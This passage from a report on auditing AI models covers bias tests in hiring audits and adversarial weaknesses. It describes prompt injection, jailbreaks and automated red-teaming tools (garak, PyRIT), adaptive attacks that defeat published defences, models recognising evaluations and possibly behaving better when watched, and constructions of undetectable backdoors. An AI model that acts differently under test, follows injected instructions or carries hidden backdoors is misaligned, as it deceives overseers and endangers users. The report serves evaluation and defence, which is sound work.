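A positive value means that w is closer to A. The test then compares two sets of target words, X and Y, using the effect size

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words).

Suppose X is John and Paul, Y is Amy and Joan, A is a list of career words and B is a list of family words. If "John" has an average cosine of 0.5 with the career words and 0.2 with the family words, its s is 0.3. Suppose the s values for the other three names are 0.1 for "Paul", −0.1 for "Amy" and −0.3 for "Joan". The two means are 0.2 and −0.2, and the standard deviation is 0.22, so d is 0.4/0.22, or about 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.

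Caliskan and colleagues measured 1.81 for this comparison, with eight names on each side, in vectors that other researchers had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. To check whether chance could explain the result, they considered other ways of dividing the 16 names into two groups of eight. Fewer than one division in 1,000 gave a larger difference.

An association of this kind may reflect a fact about the world rather than an error. In the same vectors, how strongly 50 occupation words leaned towards female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. Whether such an association does harm depends on how a system built on the vectors uses it.

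### Do biased associations lead to biased decisions?

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested hundreds of models to see whether bias in word embeddings predicts bias in the systems built on them. They made the embeddings more or less biased, then compared the WEAT score with the gap in each system's performance between groups. The tasks included hate speech detection and coreference resolution, which means working out which noun a pronoun refers to. A biased system might fail to connect "she" with "the farmer".

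The correlation for coreference was moderate and positive with one type of embedding but not with the other. No relationship held across tasks and languages, and some correlations were negative.

Mismatched measurements explain part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the tasks. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference but remained little or none for hate speech. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero could produce a performance gap of about 0.1 in F1. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports a similar problem with a different internal measure. That measure predicted behaviour well when both were measured on the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared when the internal measurement used a different dataset.

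In a modern language model, a word's vector changes with its context, so researchers usually run whole sentences through the model and compare its internal activity. These tests are therefore dynamic and need white-box access. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) compare a fine-tuned model with a reference model this way. Fine-tuning rearranges the activity, so they describe each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 neutral sentences that both models process. They then check whether sentences about a social group have moved closer to negative statements, such as "This person is unreliable."

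The size of this shift tracked the change in biased output in 15 of 18 combinations of model, training method and benchmark. Using it to detect models that had become more biased gave an AUC between 0.65 and 0.99. Measuring it takes about three minutes per model, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the benchmarks that score a model's answers.

However, the researchers produced the bias by fine-tuning on harmful data. When they trained 21 models on different proportions of that data, the measure changed in a single step between 0% and 10%. It can therefore detect such training, but not how much harmful data was used or which groups were affected. The researchers also did not separate the shift from a change in how readily the models refuse requests.

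Associations are less useful for predicting which of several unrelated models will discriminate. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight recent models to guess a person's schooling from a Chilean surname alone. The probability they gave to a high-status education was up to 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. The same models then scored applicants whose records were identical apart from the surname. In five models, the surname changed scores by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, but surnames had almost no effect on its decisions.

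Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20. Eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship, but a finer comparison of 80 combinations of model and surname pair gave a correlation of only 0.07.

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for biases that do not show in the output. They averaged a model's activity on statements by experts, subtracted the average for novices, and used the difference to represent expertise as a direction. Changing a user's stated race or gender moved the activity along this direction, although the reading level of the answers hardly changed. When the researchers pushed a Llama model's activity towards "novice", the share of job candidates it accepted fell from 95% to 41%. The representation can therefore influence decisions, but the experiment does not show that the ordinary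 differences between groups are large enough to do so.

On this evidence, an internal measure is useful for deciding which fine-tuned models to test more thoroughly, but a buyer can't use one to rule out bias or predict how a model will treat applicants.

### Changing only the name

Paired testing gives a model two inputs that are identical except for a name or a stated group. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious job applications. Paired testing works with black-box access, so a customer can test a remote service.

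Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models. For each of 6,006 real US job postings, they created four pairs of candidates. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to offering a telephone interview.

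GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave a "yes" answer 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The 2023 model also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only older model in the comparison.

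Pairing makes small gaps easier to detect, because pairs in which both candidates get the same answer contribute nothing to the gap. Of the 24,024 pairs that GPT-3.5-turbo judged, only 1,396 received different answers. The White name won in b = 953 of these and the Black name in c = 443. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

An unbiased model would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

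Without pairing, a tester who wants to distinguish two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts per group. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 50% and 55%, n is about 1,560. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. By contrast, about 60 prompts are enough to see a fault at least once if it occurs 5% of the time.

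Pairing can considerably reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the same five-point gap arises because 7.5% of pairs favour one group and 2.5% favour the other, while the remaining 90% get matching answers. About 310 pairs are then enough to detect the gap.

### Why large audits disagree

Other audits have found an advantage for men, or no clear advantage for anyone. The results differ partly because the researchers varied different things and measured different answers.

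In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Each model did this in two roles, as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

The versions also differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. The researchers tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés with four of the models. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, whereas a male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. An audit that changed only the names would have found a smaller gap.

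Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, stated each candidate's group outright instead of implying it with a name. Across 177 occupations, models adapted to human instructions and norms through alignment training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

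To isolate the effect of alignment, the researchers compared ten models with their versions from before this training. With alignment, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew roughly fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew by 152%. But the earlier versions barely responded to qualifications either, and the weight on qualifications grew by 235% to 352%. Alignment therefore made these models more sensitive to everything in the application, though the disability penalty grew less than the weight on qualifications.

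In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the names. They planned 36 comparisons, which at the 5% level would produce nearly two false alarms on average even if no model were biased. After they corrected for this, none of the differences remained significant.

They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test what the audit could detect. The audit measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The null result is therefore much better evidence against large biases than against small ones. A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as any demographic difference they measured, so an auditor who always lists one group first could mistake the effect of position for demographic bias.

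Models may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed one profile under four names, the models ranked all four equally. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the candidates also differed in quality. Ranking identical résumés side by side therefore reveals little, although the equal rankings do not prove that the models were hiding a preference, since they also tied otherwise identical candidates who differed only in a hobby.

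The surrounding prompt can also affect how much bias an audit finds. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that adding a description of a company's culture or a demand for selectivity brought back race and gender biases of up to 12% in models that had looked fair in simpler tests. An employer should therefore audit the model with the prompt and type of decision that its own system will use.

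### Bias that appears only on certain topics

Some biases appear only when a prompt mentions a particular subject. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. The company's researchers gave it 50 programming tasks under 121 system prompts and repeated each combination five times. Some prompts stated who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", which had no bearing on the task. A second language model judged the security of the code. On 85 responses that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

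With no such additions, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused 45% of requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied. (The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an incident record from two months earlier, gives a larger effect of nearly twice as many flaws for some groups.)

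The Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. Distinguishing 19% from 27.2% takes about 410 responses per group by the formula above, but each system prompt received only 250. Comparing 120 prompts with the baseline would also produce about six false alarms at the 5% level. The subject matter is more persuasive, because the effects CrowdStrike singles out concern subjects known to be sensitive for the Chinese government.

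Someone may have trained the model to write insecure code for these groups, which would make the behavior a backdoor, but CrowdStrike considers this unlikely. The company suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have taught it negative associations with certain names, which then affected its code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad, unintended effects. The flawed code could also be a partial refusal, given how often the model refused outright.

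CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to decide. It found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training an existing model on R1's answers. This suggests that training on R1's answers can pass the pattern on, but it doesn't show how R1 acquired it. Running the same test on R1's own base model would show whether the gap was there before the later training.

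To a tester, the behaviour resembles a backdoor with an abstract trigger, but it may exist without anyone having planted it, like the natural triggers in image classifiers. An ordinary coding benchmark would seldom mention Tibet, so it would measure a rate close to 19%. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would probably miss the behaviour too, because it flags insecure code only when a candidate trigger more than doubles the rate.

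A more suitable test combines a list of sensitive subjects with tasks where they are irrelevant, as CrowdStrike did. The tester doesn't need to know the exact phrase that triggers the bias, but still has to think of the subject.

### Which differences are unfair?

A scan can measure a difference in treatment, but deciding whether the difference is unfair requires a standard, and reasonable standards conflict. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use two common ones. Equality of opportunity means qualified people in each group have the same chance of selection. Predictive parity means the people selected from each group are equally likely to be qualified.

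Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified in the first and 20 in the second. A model selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are equal. It selects 45 people from the first group, of whom 40 (89%) are qualified, and 24 from the second, of whom 16 (67%) are qualified. The model therefore fails a standard that requires selected applicants to be equally likely to be qualified in both groups. It would also fail a standard of equal selection rates, because it selects people from the first group almost twice as often.

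Paired tests avoid this conflict by making the qualifications identical, but they still depend on the assumption that a person's group should make no difference. Gao and colleagues accept that assumption for race and gender, and regard a preference in either direction as unfair. Someone who wants hiring to compensate for past discrimination would disagree. Identical treatment is also a doubtful standard for disability, since US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations. A company may have no right to act on a model's inference about a group, even if the inference is statistically accurate.

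Choosing which groups to compare is also a judgement. The hiring audits described above compare candidates by race, gender or disability, so they would not detect discrimination by caste. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another that swapped names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

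## Which weaknesses appear only under adversarial inputs?

The main weaknesses are jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and errors on slightly altered inputs. Ordinary prompts seldom trigger them, and the weights usually look normal because no one planted anything in them. Testers therefore look for these weaknesses by attacking the running model. Formal verification, the static alternative, can prove that some small networks resist every attack within a limited range, but it can't yet do this for a large language model.

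### Nothing to compare the weights with

Adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs described earlier, work on almost any kind of model, while jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user's attempt to make a model act against its designer's intent. In a prompt injection, a third party works against the user, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the user's AI assistant will read. Data leakage can mean that a model repeats private text from its training data or sends a user's conversation to an outside server.

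All of these faults come from the same weights that do the useful work. A classifier must draw a boundary between its classes, and some inputs will lie close to it. A language model learns to follow instructions in text, and a stranger's email reaches it as tokens, just as the user's request does. Subtracting a reference model's weights helps little because the reference usually has the same weakness. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests is an exception, since it may leave a visible weight difference. Training a detector on labelled models would require examples without the weakness, and hardly any exist. An attacker with white-box access can use the weights to guide a search for harmful inputs, much as in trigger inversion, but that search requires running the model.

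### How an automated attack tool works

Vendors often call this kind of dynamic scan "red teaming" and reserve "model scanning" for checks on files, as Peterson does in *AI Model Scanning vs. AI Red Teaming* (2025). Two widely known open-source tools automate red teaming.

NVIDIA's garak, which Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues describe in *garak* (2024), starts from a library of probes. Each probe contains prompts aimed at one kind of weakness, such as repeating training data or following instructions hidden in encoded text. The tool can also paraphrase, translate or re-encode the prompts before it sends them. A detector then checks each reply for a failure. Some detectors look for a telltale phrase, and others are trained classifiers. One detector checks whether the software packages a model recommends exist, because an attacker could register an invented name and wait for people to install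 the package. The final report ranks the probes by the share of prompts that produced a failure.

Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of prompts makes an audit brittle and covers little of what a model might receive. They therefore include an adaptive probe, in which a second language model converses with the target and writes each message in response to the target's last reply. They trained this attacker on conversations that had made models fail.

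Microsoft's PyRIT can also run such conversations. The tester gives an attacking model an objective, a scorer judges the target's replies, and the attacker uses the conversation so far to revise its approach (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, *PyRIT*, 2024). In a demonstration, GPT-4o played the attacker against Gandalf, a game in which a chatbot guards a password at each of ten levels, and obtained the first four passwords. Microsoft's testers had already used PyRIT in more than 100 operations.

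### From 1% to over 95%

A defence that passes a fixed test set can fail against an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose prompts, score the results and use the best prompts to write the next batch. Against most of the defences, the success rate rose above 90%.

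Two of the defences are meant to keep a model on its task, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. The researchers measured success rates as low as 1% for a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both defences. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

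The researchers gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to test whether each defence could hold, not how much effort it would take to break. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to what a casual attacker could achieve. They do show that resisting a list of old attacks is weak evidence of security, since a developer can make a model resist that list without making it resist much else.

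Developers have since begun to train models against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted indirect prompt injection (instructions that arrive in third-party content) on 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. OpenAI retired two older injection tests because recent models passed them too easily. It tests for jailbreaks with a fixed set of prompts and with attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to recognise one attacker's style.

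Anthropic's models show a similar improvement. According to a consultancy's summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card (Digital Applied, 2026), adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. These results are much better than those of the 2025 defences, but the tests are not directly comparable because Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence. No one knows how the newer models would perform against attacks tuned in the same way.

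### How many attempts does the attacker get?

Even a failure rate of 0.21% per query would give an attacker a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and an 88% chance in 1,000, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent. The failures may all come from a few scenarios that break easily, in which case attacks on the other scenarios would fail no matter how often they were repeated. The average failure rate can't distinguish this case from one where failures are spread evenly across scenarios.

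For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI therefore reports how attack success changes with the number of attempts, and counts the model as safe only if it resists every one. The Claude Fable 5 figure of 0.41% came from a test with 200 attempts per scenario, and its meaning also depends on what was counted. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeed, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. The model is far more secure if 0.41% is instead the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds within 200 attempts.

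Testers also benefit from repeating prompts, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends testing at scale partly to estimate how likely a failure is.

### When the judge is wrong

Large tests need an automatic judge, usually another language model, and its mistakes distort the measured attack success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of attacked models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better than chance. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on another model's answers.

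A judge's false positives most inflate the measured success of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack that tries 10,000 variations of a request would produce about ten false successes, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. One correction is to multiply each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, so a reported rate of 80% becomes 20% if only a quarter of the flagged outputs are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

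The near-chance accuracy partly overstates the problem, because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals, and because the judges were older models. But success rates count flagged outputs, so the judges' accuracy on those outputs still matters. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their successful attacks by hand.

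Judging what an agent does may be easier than judging what a chatbot writes. In *SIRAJ* (2025), a judge agreed with human labels on 94 of 100 agent runs. But if only a few of those runs were unsafe, the six disagreements could make up many of the runs it flagged as unsafe.

### Testing the model or the whole system

An attack's success rate also depends on the safeguards around the model. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the finished product, so the results should overstate how easily a user could get harmful help.

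Putting a model inside an agent can make adversarial inputs more dangerous. A chatbot that obeys a hidden instruction may only write a strange reply, whereas an agent with access to email and files can send private data to the attacker or delete it. The agent also reads web pages and messages that the user has never checked, which gives attackers more places to put instructions. A tester who only types prompts into a chat window will miss these routes. The testing tool PyRIT can place an attack in an email or on a website and test whether the system acts on it. The result applies only to the tools and permissions the agent had during the test, so a company that later gives it access to a payment system would need to test again.

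### Does the model recognise the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the internal activity of six models. At the best layer, the probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Some models also say outright that they suspect a test. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic said it still considered the model safe but urgently needed more realistic tests.

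Anthropic declined to publish full results for three families of extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, according to a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). The model's responses had often identified the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real case. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for the same reason.

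More recent figures are harder to interpret. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. GPT-5.6 Sol voiced this awareness at a rate of 16% in alignment tests, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Apollo Research, which ran those tests, warned that the model might be less aware of being tested or might just say so less often.

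Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting experiments. In one, adding or removing reasoning about being in a test changed how often models took covert actions. In another, which used open-weight models, similar changes had little or no effect on the answers. Researchers have also trained a model to behave differently when it recognises a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. A tester with black-box access could not make that adjustment.

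If a model can recognise tests, this casts doubt mainly on clean results. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists whether or not the model recognised the test. If 3,000 independent prompts produce no failures, a tester would normally conclude that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But if the model recognised 2,700 of them and behaved better as a result, only the other 300 are evidence about real use, and the tester does not know which ones they are. Those 300 can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, and cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

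### Proving that no attack exists

Formal verification avoids the problem of untried inputs by reasoning about a whole range of them at once. Take a network with one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x).

The output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the network makes an error if y exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out an error, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which no value of x can cause.

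A better method bounds each neuron with a straight line in x. Over this range, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels, so y is at most 1. This proves that no value in the range, tested or not, causes an error.

In larger networks, even these bounds are often too loose. The verifier then splits the range and bounds each part separately, a method called branch and bound. In this example, it could split at zero, so that one neuron is always 0 in each half and simple ranges are enough to show that y is at most 1. The method becomes difficult when there are many splits, since 50 neurons that might be either on or off can produce 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 10¹⁵.

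The calculation is static because it applies the weights to ranges instead of running the model on particular inputs. Many tools also run the model to look for a counterexample, since finding one settles the question quickly.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 tools under fixed time limits. The best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics cards. The table gives three results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

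| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved safe | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. Some of the VGG16 questions allowed a change to only one pixel, whereas the transformer questions allowed a tiny change to every pixel. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound, and the transformer benchmark's organisers had already cut the models to two or three layers. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and the transformer benchmark contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

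Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, though this involves a trade-off. One such network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% that the network would keep the correct label under every permitted change. For another 6.6%, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. The winner gave one wrong answer, the runner-up gave none, and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, gave 94. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a case close to the limit could turn out differently on the deployed system.

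### Why language models remain out of reach

The vision transformers in the table have at most 76,000 parameters, about 100,000 times fewer than an 8-billion-parameter language model. The competition also included larger transformers, but the questions about them let only four or five input numbers vary. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) explains that the bounds get looser with each attention layer, until the result is too vague to be useful. A faster computer would not fix this without tighter bounds.

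It is also unclear what a verifier should prove. For an image, a limit on how much each pixel can change defines a range of numbers. Text has no equally convenient range, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The competition's sentence classifiers avoid this difficulty by starting from 30 numbers that a separate language model calculated from the sentence. A proof covers what the small classifier does with those numbers, but not how the language model produced them. No one can yet write "the answer is harmful" as a simple limit on the output, like y > 1.5, either.

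*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) points out that current guarantees at that scale don't cover the model's worst case. Some apply to a filter around the model, and others to its average behaviour on a given distribution of prompts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to guarantee limits on the probability of rare failures, which earlier methods could only estimate. A limit on how often a model fails on typical prompts helps predict accidents, but an attacker can choose a prompt that ordinary users would almost never write.

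## Can a backdoor be built that no scanner detects?

Proofs show that a backdoor no scanner can detect can be built into some kinds of model, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The attackers in these proofs directly choose a model's weights, its architecture or the random numbers used in training. Most attackers in scanner tests instead fine-tune a model on poisoned examples, and the theoretical results for that kind of attack are more favorable to the defender.

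### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell guaranteed approvals by telling applicants which insignificant digits of their application to change. The bank would test the model on past applications and find nothing wrong.

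Training uses random numbers, so an honest procedure can produce many different models. A malicious procedure can too, and it also produces a secret key for activating the backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D flags a backdoored model] − Pr[D flags an honest model]|

is negligible. A test that flags 30% of both kinds has a difference of zero and is useless. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

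Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box undetectability covers tests that also have every weight and the training data. Both definitions include scanners that nobody has invented yet, so a better scanner could overturn a proof only by breaking its underlying assumption.

### A trigger that nobody can forge

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. A checker built into the model overrides the normal answer if the signature is valid and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

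A black-box tester would have to forge a signature to see any difference. If a random guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a tester making a billion guesses a second would need about 10²² years on average. Fragments of the trigger don't activate this backdoor, although they often activated the trained backdoors in Microsoft's tests. The construction works for any classifier. It is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who sees valid triggered inputs can't make a new one, because each signature fits only one message.

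An inspector with white-box access could find the checker by comparing the network with a published design, as with other architectural backdoors, because Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide it. The inspector still couldn't produce an input that activates it. Retraining may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

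### A key hidden in the random numbers

The white-box construction applies to a simpler kind of model, which uses random Fourier features. For an input x, the model computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The vectors gᵢ and the constants bᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. An honest supplier draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but makes gᵢ·k almost exactly a whole number plus a half.

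Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 3.5, adding k raises the total to 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the sum does too, and the classification flips whatever the trained weights are.

Someone who knew k could easily see the pattern in the gᵢ. Without k, telling them from ordinary random vectors means solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. A fast algorithm for it would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers rely on to resist attacks by quantum computers. If those problems are hard, no efficient weight statistic, including the singular values that TrojAI teams used, can detect the backdoor.

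The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the supplier ran the right program therefore doesn't protect the buyer unless it also covers the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply these numbers, or that several parties could generate them together. This suits a buyer who only rents computing power, but not one who relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

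One weakness of the backdoor is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and obtain k. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a more basic weakness: someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that are stronger than the backdoor's. The backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power over the model, even if it is undetectable.

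### Running the construction in Python

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with two standard Python numerical libraries. Their main model had 64 inputs and 1,200 random features. It classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a model without a backdoor. Adding the key flipped 86.9% of its answers, and more than 99% after they set one parameter closer to what the proof requires. They ran six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, and none found a significant difference from a clean model.

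This shows that the mechanism works without specialist cryptographic software, but it is much weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable at this size. Collins and colleagues also ran the tests on two clean models and again found no difference, but that only shows that the tests don't raise false alarms. They would have needed to run the tests on a backdoor known to be detectable to show that the tests could catch one. The hardness proof concerns what happens as the dimensions grow, and nobody has shown that the problem is hard with 64 or 128 inputs.

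The experiment also illustrates Bogdanov and colleagues' criticism. A random fake key flipped 49% of the answers, so an attacker without the real key would need only about two attempts per input.

### Extending the proofs to trained networks

Few suppliers sell random-feature models. For an ordinary trained network, nobody can write down the distribution of clean weights, so it is unclear what a backdoored model has to resemble.

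In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) assume that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand. In a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically. If suppliers obfuscate their networks this way, a malicious supplier can add a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor to a network trained by any method. Text has no insignificant digits in which to hide a signal, so for language models the researchers use steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text.

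Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use. A buyer would also have good reason to suspect an obfuscated network, since suppliers normally publish plain ones.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) describes a more practical attack on trained image classifiers. The attacker adds random noise to some weights in the last layers and hides a faint pattern in it, which steers triggered images to a chosen class. Finding the pattern is at least as hard as a version of sparse principal component analysis that requires distinguishing vectors drawn from N(0, I) from those drawn from N(0, I + θvvᵀ). The latter vary slightly more along v, an unknown direction with few nonzero entries. Researchers believe that no efficient method can detect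 this difference when θ is small enough.

The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has the noise but not the pattern. The table gives averages over ten runs for two of the three architectures tested.

| Classifier | Images | Accuracy with noise only | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
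| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Traffic signs | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 photographs | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Vision transformer | House numbers | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Vision transformer | Traffic signs | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

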